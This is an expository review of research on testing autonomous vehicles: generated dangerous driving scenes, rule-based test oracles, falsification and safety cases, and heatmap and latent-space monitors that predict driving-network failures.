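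*A stress testing framework for autonomous system verification and validation (v&v)* (Falco and Gilpin, 2021) proposes stress testing as a way to check autonomous systems. Gilpin's later talk on accountability layers describes a two-part framework that generates difficult scenes, then detects and explains errors in them before the car is deployed. To make the scenes, Gilpin tried asking the image generator DALL-E for fallen signs, shadows in front of tunnels, and trucks carrying traffic lights.

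The most developed part of this work is DANGER, a program that adds dangerous manoeuvres to existing driving scenes. Xu, Mi and Gilpin introduced it in *A Framework for Generating Dangerous Scenes for Testing Robustness* (2022) because standard driving datasets contain few errors or difficult manoeuvres. Xu's *A Framework for Generating Dangerous Scenes* (2023) describes it in full.

DANGER picks a vehicle in a recorded scene, computes a new path for it and redraws the images to match. To cut in front of the camera car, for example, the vehicle moves sideways by a distance $y$ after travelling $x$ metres forward:

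$$y = y_e\left(\frac{x}{x_e} - \frac{1}{2\pi}\sin\frac{2\pi x}{x_e}\right)$$

Here $x_e$ is the length of the manoeuvre and $y_e$ is the total sideways shift. The vehicle points straight ahead at both ends of this curve, as it would in a real lane change. Xu applied five manoeuvres with 18 settings each to Virtual KITTI, a computer-drawn copy of real street scenes, and produced 90 new scenes with 4,527 images.

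To measure how difficult the scenes were, Xu used a network that predicts the next video frame. The score is high when the prediction is wrong about pixels that show people or vehicles, especially near the camera car. These are the average scores:

| Manoeuvre | Original scene | Altered scenes |
|---|---|---|
| A car pulls out of a parking space | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| An oncoming car cuts across | 0.04 | 0.07 |
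| A car cuts in | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| A car weaves from side to side | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| A car ahead brakes | 0.13 | 0.26 |

Each row has its own scale, so only the two numbers within a row are comparable. Three manoeuvres roughly doubled the score and the other two hardly changed it. The score measures surprise rather than danger. In one braking scene it peaked partway through, and Xu suspects this was because the drawing software made the car vanish for a moment.

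Xu also asked 100 people to rate the scenes from 1 to 10. They gave average scores of 7 to 8 for realism and found most of the manoeuvres risky, except for the braking. Xu suggests that they may not have watched the braking clips to the end, since these lasted almost a minute.

These results show that DANGER can make scenes that look plausible and often surprise a video predictor, but not that the scenes reveal faults in a car, because Xu didn't test a driving system on them. The thesis also compares heatmaps of what a network responded to before and after the changes, but only by eye. The drawing software produced poor images from real Waymo recordings when it hadn't been trained on them.

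### Using common sense to write the test

The everyday knowledge behind a reasonableness monitor can also keep impossible scenes out of a test. In Bozzato, Eiter and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Reasoning for Scene Generation*, the starting point is a weakness that an engineer suspects, such as a car that stops in the wrong place when a junction has both a stop sign and a stop line. A logic solver then edits the description of a recorded scene so that the new version meets three conditions:

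- It is realistic, so traffic signs, for example, usually stay where they are.
- It contains the feature that the engineer wants to test.
- It differs from the original as little as possible.

The last condition makes the method useful for generating follow-up scenes for reason tests, because small changes make it easier to tell which feature the car responded to. The solver also handles exceptions better than Gilpin's list of hurricanes and floods. For example, a general rule that dogs are harmless can be overridden by a rule that they are dangerous in a more specific context. However, the software is a proof of concept that works through a few cases, and other software would have to turn the descriptions it produces into images.

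Everyday knowledge could also provide the standard for judging whether a car passes a test. Gilpin's early monitor took its rules for driving plans from one state's manual. In *Semi-Automated Synthesis of Driving Rules* (2023), Ortiz, Gilpin and Cardenas extended this to handbooks from 12 US and three Australian states. They suggest using the rules to check whether a simulated car follows the laws and best practices of the place it was trained for. In Arizona, for instance, drivers have to slow down immediately in a severe dust storm.

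Their program picked out sentences by keyword, as Gilpin's earlier script had, and turned them into rules. Of roughly 520 results, 67 were correct without changes. The researchers corrected another 205 by hand, though a table in the paper lists 212, and about 245 had nothing to do with driving actions. The program hardly worked on some handbooks. The text extracted from Tasmania's had spaces in the middle of words, and much of Western Australia's was inside diagrams.

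Mistakes in the rules matter a lot if the rules decide which cars pass. Under one handbook, drivers who see an emergency vehicle while in an intersection should continue through. The program left out the condition about the emergency vehicle and produced the rule that a car in an intersection should continue through it. A tester using this rule would fail a car for stopping in an intersection to avoid a pedestrian. Andolfi, who reviewed the work for a neuro-symbolic AI journal, found its accuracy unsatisfactory and blamed both the text extraction and the construction of the rules.

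Even a correct rule may be too vague to use as an oracle. "Reduce your speed" gives no target speed, so testers would need to choose one before they could fail a car for driving too fast.

### Generated traffic

Since then, more researchers have started using generative AI to make tests. In *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Song, Ye and colleagues (2025) reviewed 91 studies, most of which used generative AI to create or alter driving scenarios. They also identified 27 limitations. Common ones included poor handling of situations that are rare in the training data, which are often the situations testers want most.

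Generated traffic can also be physically impossible. In *VFSI*, Chauhan and Gilpin (2025) found that about half the vehicle paths generated by SceneDiffuser++, a leading traffic simulator, broke basic rules. Vehicles collided, left the road or appeared inside buildings. Engineers learn little from a failed test in such a scene, because no car could be expected to avoid a vehicle that suddenly emerges from a building.

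SceneDiffuser++ is a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and turns it into vehicle paths step by step. Chauhan and Gilpin left the model unchanged but adjusted the paths at each step to reduce a penalty. For two vehicles a distance $d$ apart, the collision part of the penalty is

$$\left(\frac{1}{d} - \frac{1}{2}\right)^2 \quad \text{if } d < 2 \text{ metres, and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

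It grows quickly as the vehicles get closer, which pushes their paths apart. Another part penalises speeds above 30 metres per second. On 200 urban scenarios from Waymo's public data, this method, VFSI, compared as follows with the original model and with simply discarding bad results:

| Method | Valid paths | Collisions | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SceneDiffuser++ | 50.3% | 24.6% | 82 ms |
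| SceneDiffuser++, discarding bad results | 85.2% | 10.3% | 312 ms |
| VFSI | 94.2% | 8.1% | 94 ms |

The paths also came slightly closer to those of real traffic, so the rules didn't make the simulation less realistic overall. But the rules worked less well in the scenes that matter most for safety. Validity fell to 76.3% in very dense traffic, and sudden manoeuvres around obstacles often broke the limits on motion.

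A rule meant to exclude impossible behavior can also exclude things real drivers do. The speed limit in the penalty is about 67 mph, so the Tesla that followed the truck at 80 mph would have violated it. Chauhan and Gilpin measured the quality of the simulated traffic but did not test a car in it, so their results don't show whether better traffic reveals more faults.

*Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes SCENGE, which tests driving models by turning a harmless scene into a dangerous one and then making it more complex. It exposed more severe collisions in several driving models that had learned by trial and error.

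*RiskStage* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of the oracle problem. Its program adds an aggressive vehicle to a recorded nuScenes scene and redraws what all six cameras would show. It keeps the scene only if the camera car would crash on its recorded path but could avoid the crash by some combination of changing speed and moving sideways. A crash in such a scene is a clear failure, because the program has already found a way to avoid it.

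The program took 112 seconds on average to make a usable scenario, compared with more than 20 minutes for two earlier methods. It succeeded with 119 of 150 scenes. Xie and colleagues used the scenarios to expose weaknesses in three end-to-end driving models. Training the models further on such scenarios cut their collision rates on the dangerous test scenes by 8.6% to 12.5%, compared with models given extra training on ordinary scenes.

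These tests judge the models by outcomes such as collisions. A model would pass even if it swerved away from the aggressive vehicle because it mistook a shadow for a wall. But the scenarios would work well for testing a model's reasons, since testers can edit them and know exactly what they added.

### Do reason tests find faults that outcome tests miss?

None of these works measured how well an explanation serves as a test before a car is deployed. Studies of explanations mostly used constructed scenes, rules or traffic, while tests of driving models examined the models' behavior. Gilpin proposed a feedback loop that uses explanations to choose what to test next, but it has not been measured.

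Reason tests may well find more faults than outcome tests, since a fault like the swapped labels doesn't affect any outcome in ordinary traffic. But a large enough set of outcome tests might include the unusual scene in which the fault does matter, such as the ambulance with a pedestrian in its way. The practical advantage of reason tests would then be finding the fault sooner. Whether they do depends on how much time testers lose on false explanations and on follow-up scenes that reveal nothing.

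A fair comparison would give both methods the same number of simulated drives, because running extra scenes will find more faults no matter why they were chosen.

### Why passing tests is not proof

Tests can't prove that a car always behaves as required, no matter how many it passes, but a single failure is enough to disprove it. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues, March 2026) distinguishes two ways of checking a system. Verification tries to determine whether the system can ever reach an unsafe state. Falsification runs simulations to look for one case where it does.

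Verification would be far more reassuring, but no general procedure can verify every system. In practice, it works for fairly simple systems or under special restrictions. It is especially hard for a neural network that steers from camera images, because the network has so many parameters and possible inputs.

Elimelech and colleagues therefore try to reduce the computation that falsification requires. Their program changes a simulated environment a little at a time and recomputes only the part of the drive that the change affects. On a simulated car that uses a neural network to avoid obstacles, it found failures more efficiently than other search methods.

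How much do passed tests show? Suppose a car has a probability $p$ of failing on each drive, and it completes $N$ independent drives without a failure. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set the chance of such a perfect record to 5%:

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad p \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

After 3,000 perfect drives, the failure rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. Even if all of Uber's roughly 50,000 drives along the Tempe route had been perfect without anyone taking over, they would have shown only that the failure rate was probably below about one in 17,000.

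The formula is also valid only if the tests resemble the drives the car will make later, so it doesn't apply to scenes that engineers chose because they were difficult. Simulated tests often don't represent real conditions well enough to reveal critical failures before deployment, a problem that MazraehKhatiri (2026) calls the "reality gap."

A reason test tries to falsify an explanation of a car's behaviour, such as the claim that it recognises traffic lights carried on a truck as cargo. If the car brakes for a glowing light on a truck, it has not consistently recognised such lights as cargo. If it drives on, the explanation has passed one test but may still be wrong.

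Engineers can sometimes prove how small parts of a car's software will behave if those parts follow explicit rules. For example, they might prove that a rule-based planner always chooses to brake when the perception software reports a pedestrian in the car's path. That proof would not cover pedestrians the perception software misses, so the car would still need tests.

### What could reason tests add to a safety case?

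Since neither tests nor proofs alone can show that a car is safe enough, companies combine different kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the car is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case divides this claim into smaller ones and gives the evidence for each and the reasoning that connects them. EU rules for approving self-driving vehicles require much of the same material. According to Song and colleagues, manufacturers must define performance requirements, test against them, document the results, run a safety management system and validate their simulators.

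Suppose the claim is that a car ignores traffic lights that don't control the road, and the evidence is that it drove past 200 simulated trucks carrying lights. The weak point is generalising from those trucks to all others. If the car recognised the lights as cargo, there is some reason to expect the same behaviour with a different truck. If it missed the lights, the 200 passes don't support the claim, and they hide a serious fault. Follow-up scenes that distinguish between these reasons would strengthen the argument or show where it fails.

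Such tests could also provide evidence that crash statistics can't. Koopman and Widen argue that an acceptably safe car has to meet several criteria, including causing less harm overall than human drivers, not shifting risk onto vulnerable people, and not driving negligently. A human driver who crosses a junction without looking is negligent even if no other car is coming. A self-driving car can have the same fault without crashing, and testing the reasons for its decisions is one way to find it.

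The argument should also cover the choice of whom to protect. In *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Menon and Alexander propose an ethics assurance case that connects ethical principles to design decisions. With a system like ADE, engineers would then have to justify a list of priorities that mentions only passengers.

Reason tests can't show how often a car will crash, so they can't establish that it is safer than human drivers. They can also weaken a safety case if assessors accept a fluent explanation without running the follow-up scenes. The results may become invalid when the company retrains the network, because the new version may make the same decision for a different reason. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, recommends continuing to assess such systems after deployment to keep the remaining risk acceptable. For reason tests, this would mean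 that after every update, the company reruns all the follow-up scenes, including those the car has always passed.

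## Can signals from inside the network reveal failures before they happen?

A network that outputs only a steering angle gives no explanation that testers could check. But its internal calculations may change before it fails. Software that detected the change could send the car a warning a few seconds early, or help testers choose which simulated drives to examine.

One such signal is the heatmap, or attention map, which uses warm colours to mark the pixels in the camera image that most affected the network's output. Engineers usually inspect heatmaps one at a time to work out what a network responded to. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) uses them to trigger an alarm automatically.

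### From heatmap to alarm

ThirdEye monitors DAVE-2, a small network from NVIDIA that keeps a car in its lane. DAVE-2 takes in a camera image and outputs a steering angle of up to 25 degrees either way. In the researchers' example, the heatmap from normal driving is brightest along the lane. A few seconds before the car leaves the road, much of the brightness is in the background instead. ThirdEye looks for such changes in five steps:

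1. It computes how much the steering angle $f(x)$ would change if each pixel of the image $x$ changed slightly, which is the derivative $\partial f(x)/\partial x$. This can differ sharply between nearly identical images, so ThirdEye averages it over 20 copies of the image with random noise added, a method called SmoothGrad.
2. It reduces the heatmap to one number. The researchers tried the average brightness, the change since the previous heatmap, and the error that a second network makes when it tries to reproduce the heatmap after training only on normal ones.
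3. It takes the highest score in each window of about one second.
4. Before deployment, it fits a statistical curve to the scores from normal driving and sets a threshold that 95% of them should fall below.
5. While the car drives, it raises an alarm whenever a window's score is above the threshold.

ThirdEye needs no examples of failures, which are hard to collect. But a 5% false alarm rate is high. With one-second windows, it means about three false alarms a minute in normal driving.

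The score for change also has an odd formula. For heatmaps $h_t$ and $h_{t-1}$ with $n$ values each, it is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h_t[i]-h_{t-1}[i]\right)$$

Increases and decreases cancel out, so if brightness moved from the road to the sky but the total stayed the same, the score would be zero. The program may handle this differently from the published formula.

### Did ThirdEye predict 98% of failures?

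Stocco and colleagues tested ThirdEye in a simulator from the online school Udacity. The car drove laps at 30 mph and failed if it left the track. They collected 349 failures from 71 laps. In 51 laps, the car met rain, snow, fog or darkness that was not in its training data. In the other 20, the weather was sunny but the network was faulty, for example because some of its training data had wrong labels. These faulty networks caused about two thirds of the failures.

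The rival method, SelfOracle, uses a separate network trained to compress and reproduce normal camera images, and raises an alarm when the copy is poor. It doesn't use the driving network. Three seconds before a failure, when the car was about 40 metres away, the best version of ThirdEye had warned of 98% of failures and SelfOracle of 75%. Only 44% of ThirdEye's warnings were correct, compared with 27% of SelfOracle's.

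The 98% may overstate how well ThirdEye predicts the moment of a failure. Stocco and colleagues set its threshold with a healthy network and counted false alarms on normal laps, though they also write that they measured precision in abnormal conditions, so the counting isn't entirely clear. If a faulty network's score stayed high for a whole lap, ThirdEye could be credited with predicting every failure in that lap. The researchers give a similar explanation for why the results stay steady from one to three seconds ahead, saying that faulty networks always have fairly high internal uncertainty. A constantly high score can help identify a bad network before deployment, but a driver can't use it to decide when to take over.

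Two of ThirdEye's authors later helped to repeat the comparison. ThirdEye's original test had used windows of 15 frames throughout, although the recordings came from machines with different frame rates. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, corrected this and tested on 265 failures. They also added deep ensembles, which are several copies of the driving network trained from different random starting points. When the copies disagree about the steering angle, the ensemble raises an alarm. The averages, with each method at its best threshold, were:

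| Method | Failures predicted | Warnings that were correct | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThirdEye | 88% | 24% | 66 |
| SelfOracle | 79% | 60% | 75 |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 94% | 78% | 90 |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 94% | 96% | 94 |

The combined score penalises missed failures much more than false alarms. Even so, ThirdEye now scored lower than SelfOracle. It was still well ahead on the faulty networks, with 84 against SelfOracle's 57, but it was 105 times slower than the ensembles because it has to compute a heatmap for every image.

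### Do newer monitors need to look inside?

*XMutant* (2025) still uses ThirdEye's score in tests of whole driving systems, and reports that the best heatmap method depends on the task and on whether the test covers the network alone or the whole system. Newer monitors mostly use other signals. *EvoEye* (2026) combines signals from all the programs in Baidu's Apollo software and retrains itself on simulated drives chosen to expose its blind spots. With a target false alarm rate of 5%, it caught a larger share of dangerous frames (its recall) than the best rival, by 15.2 percentage points in one scenario and 23.8 in another.

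Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *SRP*, read the internal data of three end-to-end driving models directly. These models keep a separate list of numbers for each nearby road user, for the car itself and for each piece of the road. The monitor computes a risk score $\ell_n$ from each of the $N$ lists and combines them:

$$g = \log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} e^{\ell_n}\right)$$

The exponential gives high scores extra weight, so one dangerous vehicle still raises the average when many others are harmless. The researchers trained the monitor to recognise the two seconds before a failure in CARLA, such as a collision or running a red light.

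On a model called DriveTransformer, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.833. AUROC is the chance that a random moment before a failure scores higher than a random safe moment, and guessing gives 0.5. A simpler monitor, which only tracks how much the car's plans and controls change from moment to moment, scored 0.715. But a real car needs an alarm threshold fixed in advance. With such thresholds, the simpler monitor warned of 60% of failures on DriveTransformer, while the new one warned of 44%. The new monitor did better on the other two models.

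Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, asked whether internal data add anything to what is already visible from outside. They trained monitors for VAD, one of the models that Liang and colleagues used, on recorded drives from nuScenes. The table gives the AUROC for two kinds of failure:

| Data given to the monitor | Planned path over 2 metres from the human driver's, on average | Planned path touches the road boundary when the human's doesn't |
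|---|---|---|
| Internal data | 0.868 | 0.780 |
| The car's motion, route command and planned path | 0.924 | 0.818 |
| Both | 0.917 | 0.802 |

The internal data predicted both kinds of failure, but the outside data predicted them better, and combining the two did not measurably improve the predictions. The result in the first column is partly circular, because the planned path helps define the failure. The second column is a fairer test, because the monitor had no map of the road boundary. Advani and colleagues found the same pattern in a network that draws lane maps.

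Their result doesn't contradict the success on DriveTransformer. Liang and colleagues mainly compared their trained monitor with scores that researchers had designed by hand, while Advani and colleagues trained both kinds of monitor on examples of failures. But it raises the standard for internal signals, which should beat a well-trained monitor of the car's motion and plans. That monitor needs no access to the network, so it would also work on software that a supplier keeps secret.

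### Is a heatmap really about the network?

In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a simple check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, which destroys what the network learned, and computed its heatmaps again. Some methods, including guided backpropagation, produced nearly the same maps as before. Such maps can't explain what the network learned, though they may look convincing because they trace the outlines of objects.

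Plain derivatives did change when the weights were randomized. ThirdEye's heatmaps are averages of derivatives, so this objection probably applies less to them. But a heatmap that passes the check may still mark the wrong pixels, because the check only shows that the heatmap depends on the weights.

Explanation methods can also disagree about the same prediction. Shreyan Mitra and Gilpin studied this "dissonance" in 2023 and proposed a way to measure it in 2024. *XMutant* cites a comparison in which three methods for explaining network failures gave dissimilar explanations for the same inputs.

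Two heatmap methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they may measure different things. A derivative measures the effect of a small change to a pixel, while other methods divide the whole output among the pixels. But an engineer who sees only one heatmap may take it for a full explanation, and may choose the method whose maps look most sensible.

### How can a signal predict failures without explaining them?

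Suppose a car drives into fog. The fog changes the camera image, which changes the heatmap, and it also makes the network steer badly. The heatmap can then predict the failure even if every pixel it marks is irrelevant to the steering. In bad weather, even a heatmap method that ignored the network's weights could predict failures well.

The deep ensembles may be a real example. Grewal and colleagues trained these networks themselves, but the failures came from recordings made for the earlier study, so the networks that disagreed were apparently not the one that had driven off the road. Their disagreement can show that a scene is difficult, but not what happened inside the network that was driving.

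A signal can also predict failures just by detecting that the car is turning. Advani and colleagues tested whether monitors could predict when the planned path would end up pointing more than 10 degrees away from the human driver's. A monitor using the network's internal data scored 0.910, and one that received only the route command, such as "turn left", scored 0.795. The route command helps because these errors are rare on straight roads and common in turns. On sharply curved paths alone, every monitor was close to guessing, so the high scores mostly came from telling turns from straight driving.

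In testing, a predictive signal is most useful for deciding where to look. If it ranks 10,000 simulated drives by risk, testers can examine the top hundred first, and a false alarm only wastes some of their time. They shouldn't also use the signal as a test oracle, to decide whether a drive passed, because the car may have driven badly even when its risk score was low. A high score also doesn't show what to repair. To find a cause, testers need to compare many failures or change something in the scene and run the network again.

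### Sorting failures into groups

Heatmaps can help engineers compare errors. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, assumed that errors with the same cause should produce similar heatmaps. Their program, HUDD, computes heatmaps for the network's internal layers as well as for the image. It measures the distance between each pair of heatmaps and repeatedly merges the closest groups. An engineer then looks at a few images from each group to find what they share.

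Most of the tests used networks that monitor the driver. One network classified the direction of a driver's gaze and made 5,371 errors, which HUDD sorted into 16 groups. Inspecting five images from each group would cover 80 images, or 1.5% of the errors. In some groups the pupil was barely visible, and in others the gaze was close to the border between two directions. One group showed eyes looking straight ahead, which wasn't among the network's possible answers. Engineers would have to add that answer, because more training images can't fix the problem.

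Another network estimated the position of the driver's head. In two of its groups, the faces had visible white teeth, which were absent from the training images. This gap in the training data is a plausible cause of the errors, and an engineer might not have thought to test for it.

HUDD also uses the groups to choose new images for retraining. It picks unlabelled images whose heatmaps resemble those in a group, and people label only these. Fahmy and colleagues compared this with two simpler ways of choosing the same number of images to label:

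| Network's task | Accuracy before | After retraining with HUDD | After the better simple method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 95.95% | 96.23% | 95.80% |
| Open or closed eyes | 88.03% | 94.41% | 92.33% |
| Head position | 44.07% | 68.13% | 66.73% |
| Facial landmarks | 44.99% | 75.23% | 73.83% |
| Traffic signs | 81.65% | 93.03% | 92.73% |
| Eyeglasses | 84.12% | 97.04% | 96.67% |

Retraining with HUDD raised accuracy by 0.28 to 30.24 percentage points, but the simple methods achieved most of that gain. HUDD beat the better simple method by 0.30 to 2.08 points. On traffic signs, the task closest to driving, HUDD gained 11.38 points and the better simple method gained 11.08 without heatmaps. The groups seem more valuable for showing engineers what kinds of errors exist than for retraining.

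HUDD uses a heatmap method called layer-wise relevance propagation, which Stocco and colleagues criticise because it can give very similar maps for images from different classes. Fahmy and colleagues chose it because it produces detailed maps for every layer. A poor map matters less here than when explaining a single image, because an engineer can check whether the images in a group share a feature. But that feature is only a suspected cause, since the white teeth might appear because the mouth is open, and the error might come from the changed shape of the face.

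### Testing the suspected cause

To test a suspected cause, engineers can change that feature and leave everything else alone. Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues (2026), in *SEFAR*, describe a program that does this with camera images. It uses no signals from inside the network. It starts from a written requirement, such as that the car must not accelerate if a vehicle is within 10 metres ahead in the same lane, and from 100 images for which the network meets it. Then it works as follows:

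1. An image generator changes a feature that shouldn't matter, such as the type or colour of the vehicle ahead, and makes ten versions of each image.
2. The network processes the new images, and the program keeps those that make it break the requirement.
3. A vision-language model compares each of these images with the original and lists what changed.
4. The program groups the lists to find the most common changes, then tests those separately.

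For this requirement, the search narrowed from the vehicle ahead to its colour, and then to particular colours. When the vehicle was green, the network wrongly accelerated in 39.7% of tests. Blue vehicles caused failures in 11.3% and trucks in 10.5%. The program also identified teal as a problem, which was not on the engineers' list of colours. Broad changes to the background caused no failures for this requirement, so image editing alone can't explain the failures with green vehicles.

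Features can also interact. Under another requirement, a car in the leftmost lane must not steer left. Changing the lighting caused failures in 29.1% of tests and changing a traffic light pole in 26.7%, but changing both raised the rate to 51.3%. Combining features can also lower the rate. Green trucks caused fewer failures (25.5%) than green vehicles in general.

Across three datasets, two of them from rovers, 93.4% of the edited images still matched the situation described in the requirement. On average, 16.3% of the tests exposed a failure. That average leaves out several combinations in which the broadest edits caused no failures, such as the background changes above, so the rate across all the features tried would be lower.

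These tests used single images, so they don't show whether a car would crash. One wrong command to accelerate might do no harm if the network corrects it in the next frame. The tests establish what in the scene triggers the error, but not why. The network may have learned to associate green with traffic lights that mean "go", but Mozumder and colleagues did not test this, and it can't be the full explanation because blue vehicles caused failures too. A heatmap that was bright over the green vehicle would show where the network was sensitive, but not what it had learned about the colour.
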